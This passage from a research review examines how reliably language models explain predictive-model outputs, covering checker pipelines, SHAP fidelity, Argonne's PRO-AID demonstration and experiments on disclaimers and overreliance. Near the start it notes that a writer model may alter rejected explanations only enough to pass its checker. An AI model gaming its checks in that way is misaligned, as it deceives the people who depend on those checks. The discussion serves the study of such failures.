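The paper's text gives the number of wrong explanations the checker blocked as 164, but this is the 182 it caught minus the 18 it refused by mistake. The choice of checker matters a great deal, since DeepSeek-R1 14B rejected only 9 of the same 209.

In this system, the checker's objections go back to the writer, which tries again. Within ten attempts, the checker accepted revised versions of nearly all of the 65 wrong explanations. Because the same checker made the final decision, the writer may have changed some of them only enough to pass. Each explanation took five to seven model calls, or about three minutes.

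In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the checking model has less to judge because it only extracts the text's claims, using the method from *How good is my story?*, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and extractor, the number of texts with a reported error fell from 30 to 3 out of 100 after two revisions. The researchers deliberately started with the worst of four batches by DeepSeek-V3, so there was more to correct than usual.

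With a critic added to improve the prose's flow, 25 to 28 texts still had errors at the end. The critic sometimes suggested grouping similar inputs, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense. This matches the Explingo result, in which better style came with more errors.

Some of the errors the system reported were not real. One text listed the four inputs in the right order, but the extractor ranked them wrongly because of vague words such as "slightly" and "minor". Taking a majority vote over the entries extracted by five models improved the results for four of the five narrators tested.

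Scores based only on matching facts are less reliable. Fan and colleagues describe a report that reversed a trial's result but got a perfect score on FActScore, a common automatic measure, because every number in the report appeared in the source.

### When every check passes

Suppose a predictive model puts the risk that a pump will fail this month at 62%. (The figures are invented.) The average risk is 20%. Vibration adds 41 points, running hours add 7 and a normal bearing temperature takes away 6:

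20 + 41 + 7 − 6 = 62

The narrator writes, "The risk of failure is 62%, compared with an average of 20%. Bearing wear has increased vibration, which adds 41 points. Running hours add 7 and a normal bearing temperature subtracts 6. The pump needs servicing." The plant services any pump with a risk above 50%.

The sum is right, every number is in the table, vibration is the most influential input, and the advice matches the plant's rule. But the bearing is fine, and the vibration sensor has worked loose and is rattling against the casing. If a technician replaces the bearing without fixing the sensor, the reading will stay high.

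A check that traces numbers would miss "bearing wear" because the phrase contains none. A stricter check could reject any cause that isn't in the table. Pan and colleagues did something similar by restricting DeepSeek's interpretations to a short list of phrases derived from the statistical model. The stricter check would remove the false cause, but the 62% would still be based on a bad reading. To find the loose sensor, the plant needs other information about the pump, such as a physical relation between its vibration and its other readings.

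### What the Argonne demonstration supports

Argonne's diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, uses relations of this kind. Its equations connect the temperatures and flows around a heat exchanger, so it could distinguish a thermocouple with 10 °C added to its reading from a fault in the exchanger itself.

Dave and colleagues placed a program called a symbolic engine between PRO-AID and GPT-4. The engine stores a graph of the faults that trigger each residual and the sensors and components involved. NEI Magazine describes this graph as the basis of the plant knowledge available to the language model. When an operator asks about a diagnosis, the engine adds the relevant facts to GPT-4's prompt. It also keeps recent readings and calculates statistics from them, in case the operator asks about a particular sensor.

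The engine limits the model's input, although Dave and colleagues say it constrains the output. They describe no program that checks the finished text. The lack of a check matters little for the fault report, because the active residuals match only one fault and a template could print the result. It matters more for questions about individual sensors, where GPT-4 interprets the statistics freely. GPT-4 reported a sudden change in the altered thermocouple and suggested a possible fault, but the reasons it gave for calling a healthy thermocouple normal didn't support that conclusion.

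The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the system eliminates hallucinations, and Dave and colleagues claim only to "address" them. They injected one fault and reported neither an error rate nor a test with operators. A system that got half of all diagnoses wrong would still pass a single test half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of diagnoses are wrong would take about 300 independent tests without an error, since

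0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The demonstration shows that a physics-based tool can identify a faulty sensor in a working loop and that GPT-4 can report the finding correctly. If the tool's equations pointed to the wrong fault, GPT-4 would presumably explain that fault just as clearly.

### Knowledge graphs and retrieval

Argonne's graph covers one small loop, but a larger knowledge graph could record how the equipment, materials and procedures of a whole plant relate to one another. In *Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Athe, Cittadino and colleagues (2025) propose using such a graph to explain a system's recommendations to nuclear operators, along with retrieval, a search step that finds relevant passages or facts and adds them to the prompt. They expect the graph to make the explanations more accurate, but they present no measurements.

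Fan and colleagues tested a form of retrieval, but measured its effect on text fidelity rather than diagnosis. All seven of their methods gave the models the same evidence, and the retrieval condition required the models to cite it. The models then reversed fewer results than with free writing but got no more of them right, because more of the reports were unclear. An unclear report is probably safer than a reversed one, but less informative.

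Results from other fields are mixed. The legal research tools that Naboulsi cites fabricated answers even though they searched a database first, but Ackermann and Emanuilov's store of facts blocked every false answer in their tests. A plant's store of facts can't contain the cause of a new fault until somebody has found it. A manual can help a model narrow down the possible causes, but it can't show which one has occurred.

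### Disclaimers, uncertainty displays and answering first

Some wrong explanations will get past any check, so designers also try to make readers more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to do this with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. One group got the plain advice. A second also got a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, a third saw highlighting on the words for which GPT-4o's uncertainty was highest, and the fourth got guidance that left out the final answer.

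These changes reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. Leaving out the answer encouraged people to rely on themselves in both tasks, but it also made them take significantly longer.

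Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a disclaimer makes people follow 85% of right answers instead of 90%, and correct 45% of wrong answers instead of 30%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the change in accuracy is

−0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = +3 points

If it is right 80% of the time, the change is

−0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = −1 point

A disclaimer that helps with a weak model can therefore do harm with a better one, unless following wrong advice is much worse than missing good advice.

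Cognitive forcing interrupts people's automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which forcing reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a 373-person experiment in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective kinds frustrating or cumbersome.

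Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is not enough by itself to stop them from following wrong advice. In the loan experiment of He and colleagues, people who were given explanations had first decided on their own, but they still gave up most of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered first, so we can't tell from it how much that step helped.

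Giving readers something to check looks more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped people reject more of the wrong ones. The drawback was that people became less willing to ask follow-up questions. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. Checking is much harder for an operator who has to open a pump than for a student with a logic question.

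### Warnings outside the prose

Readers need a warning when an input is out of distribution, even if the explanation describes the numbers perfectly. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing this warning separately from the narrative, because their simulated readers caught half as many corrupted inputs when they had a narrative. A simple range check would have caught all of those inputs, because the corrupted figure for the previous week was always outside the normal range. Real failures can be harder to detect, since each reading may be normal while the combination is not. FaultExplainer's alarm uses a measure that can respond to unusual combinations.

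The nuclear system that Athe and colleagues describe already has a separate program, called a discrepancy checker, that alerts the operator when the plant enters a state outside the training data of the system's predictive models. Earlier versions of the checker used fixed rules and explained little, so the researchers have been adding a language model to it. That could make the alert easier to understand, but it would also put the warning back into prose unless the original alert stayed on the screen.

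Neither Athe and colleagues nor Lukassen and colleagues report testing whether people notice an out-of-distribution warning, or whether they act on it when a fluent explanation beside it makes the prediction look sound. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer experiment doesn't answer this question, because the disclaimer appeared with both right and wrong advice, whereas a good out-of-distribution warning appears mainly when the input is unusual.

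False alarms could still make people ignore the detector's warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 forecasts use corrupted inputs, and the detector flags 18 of them along with 5% of the other 980. It would produce 18 + 49 = 67 warnings, about a quarter of them correct. A convincing test would have to last long enough for operators to experience those false alarms, and compare the decisions they make when they see the warning alone, the explanation alone, both, or neither.
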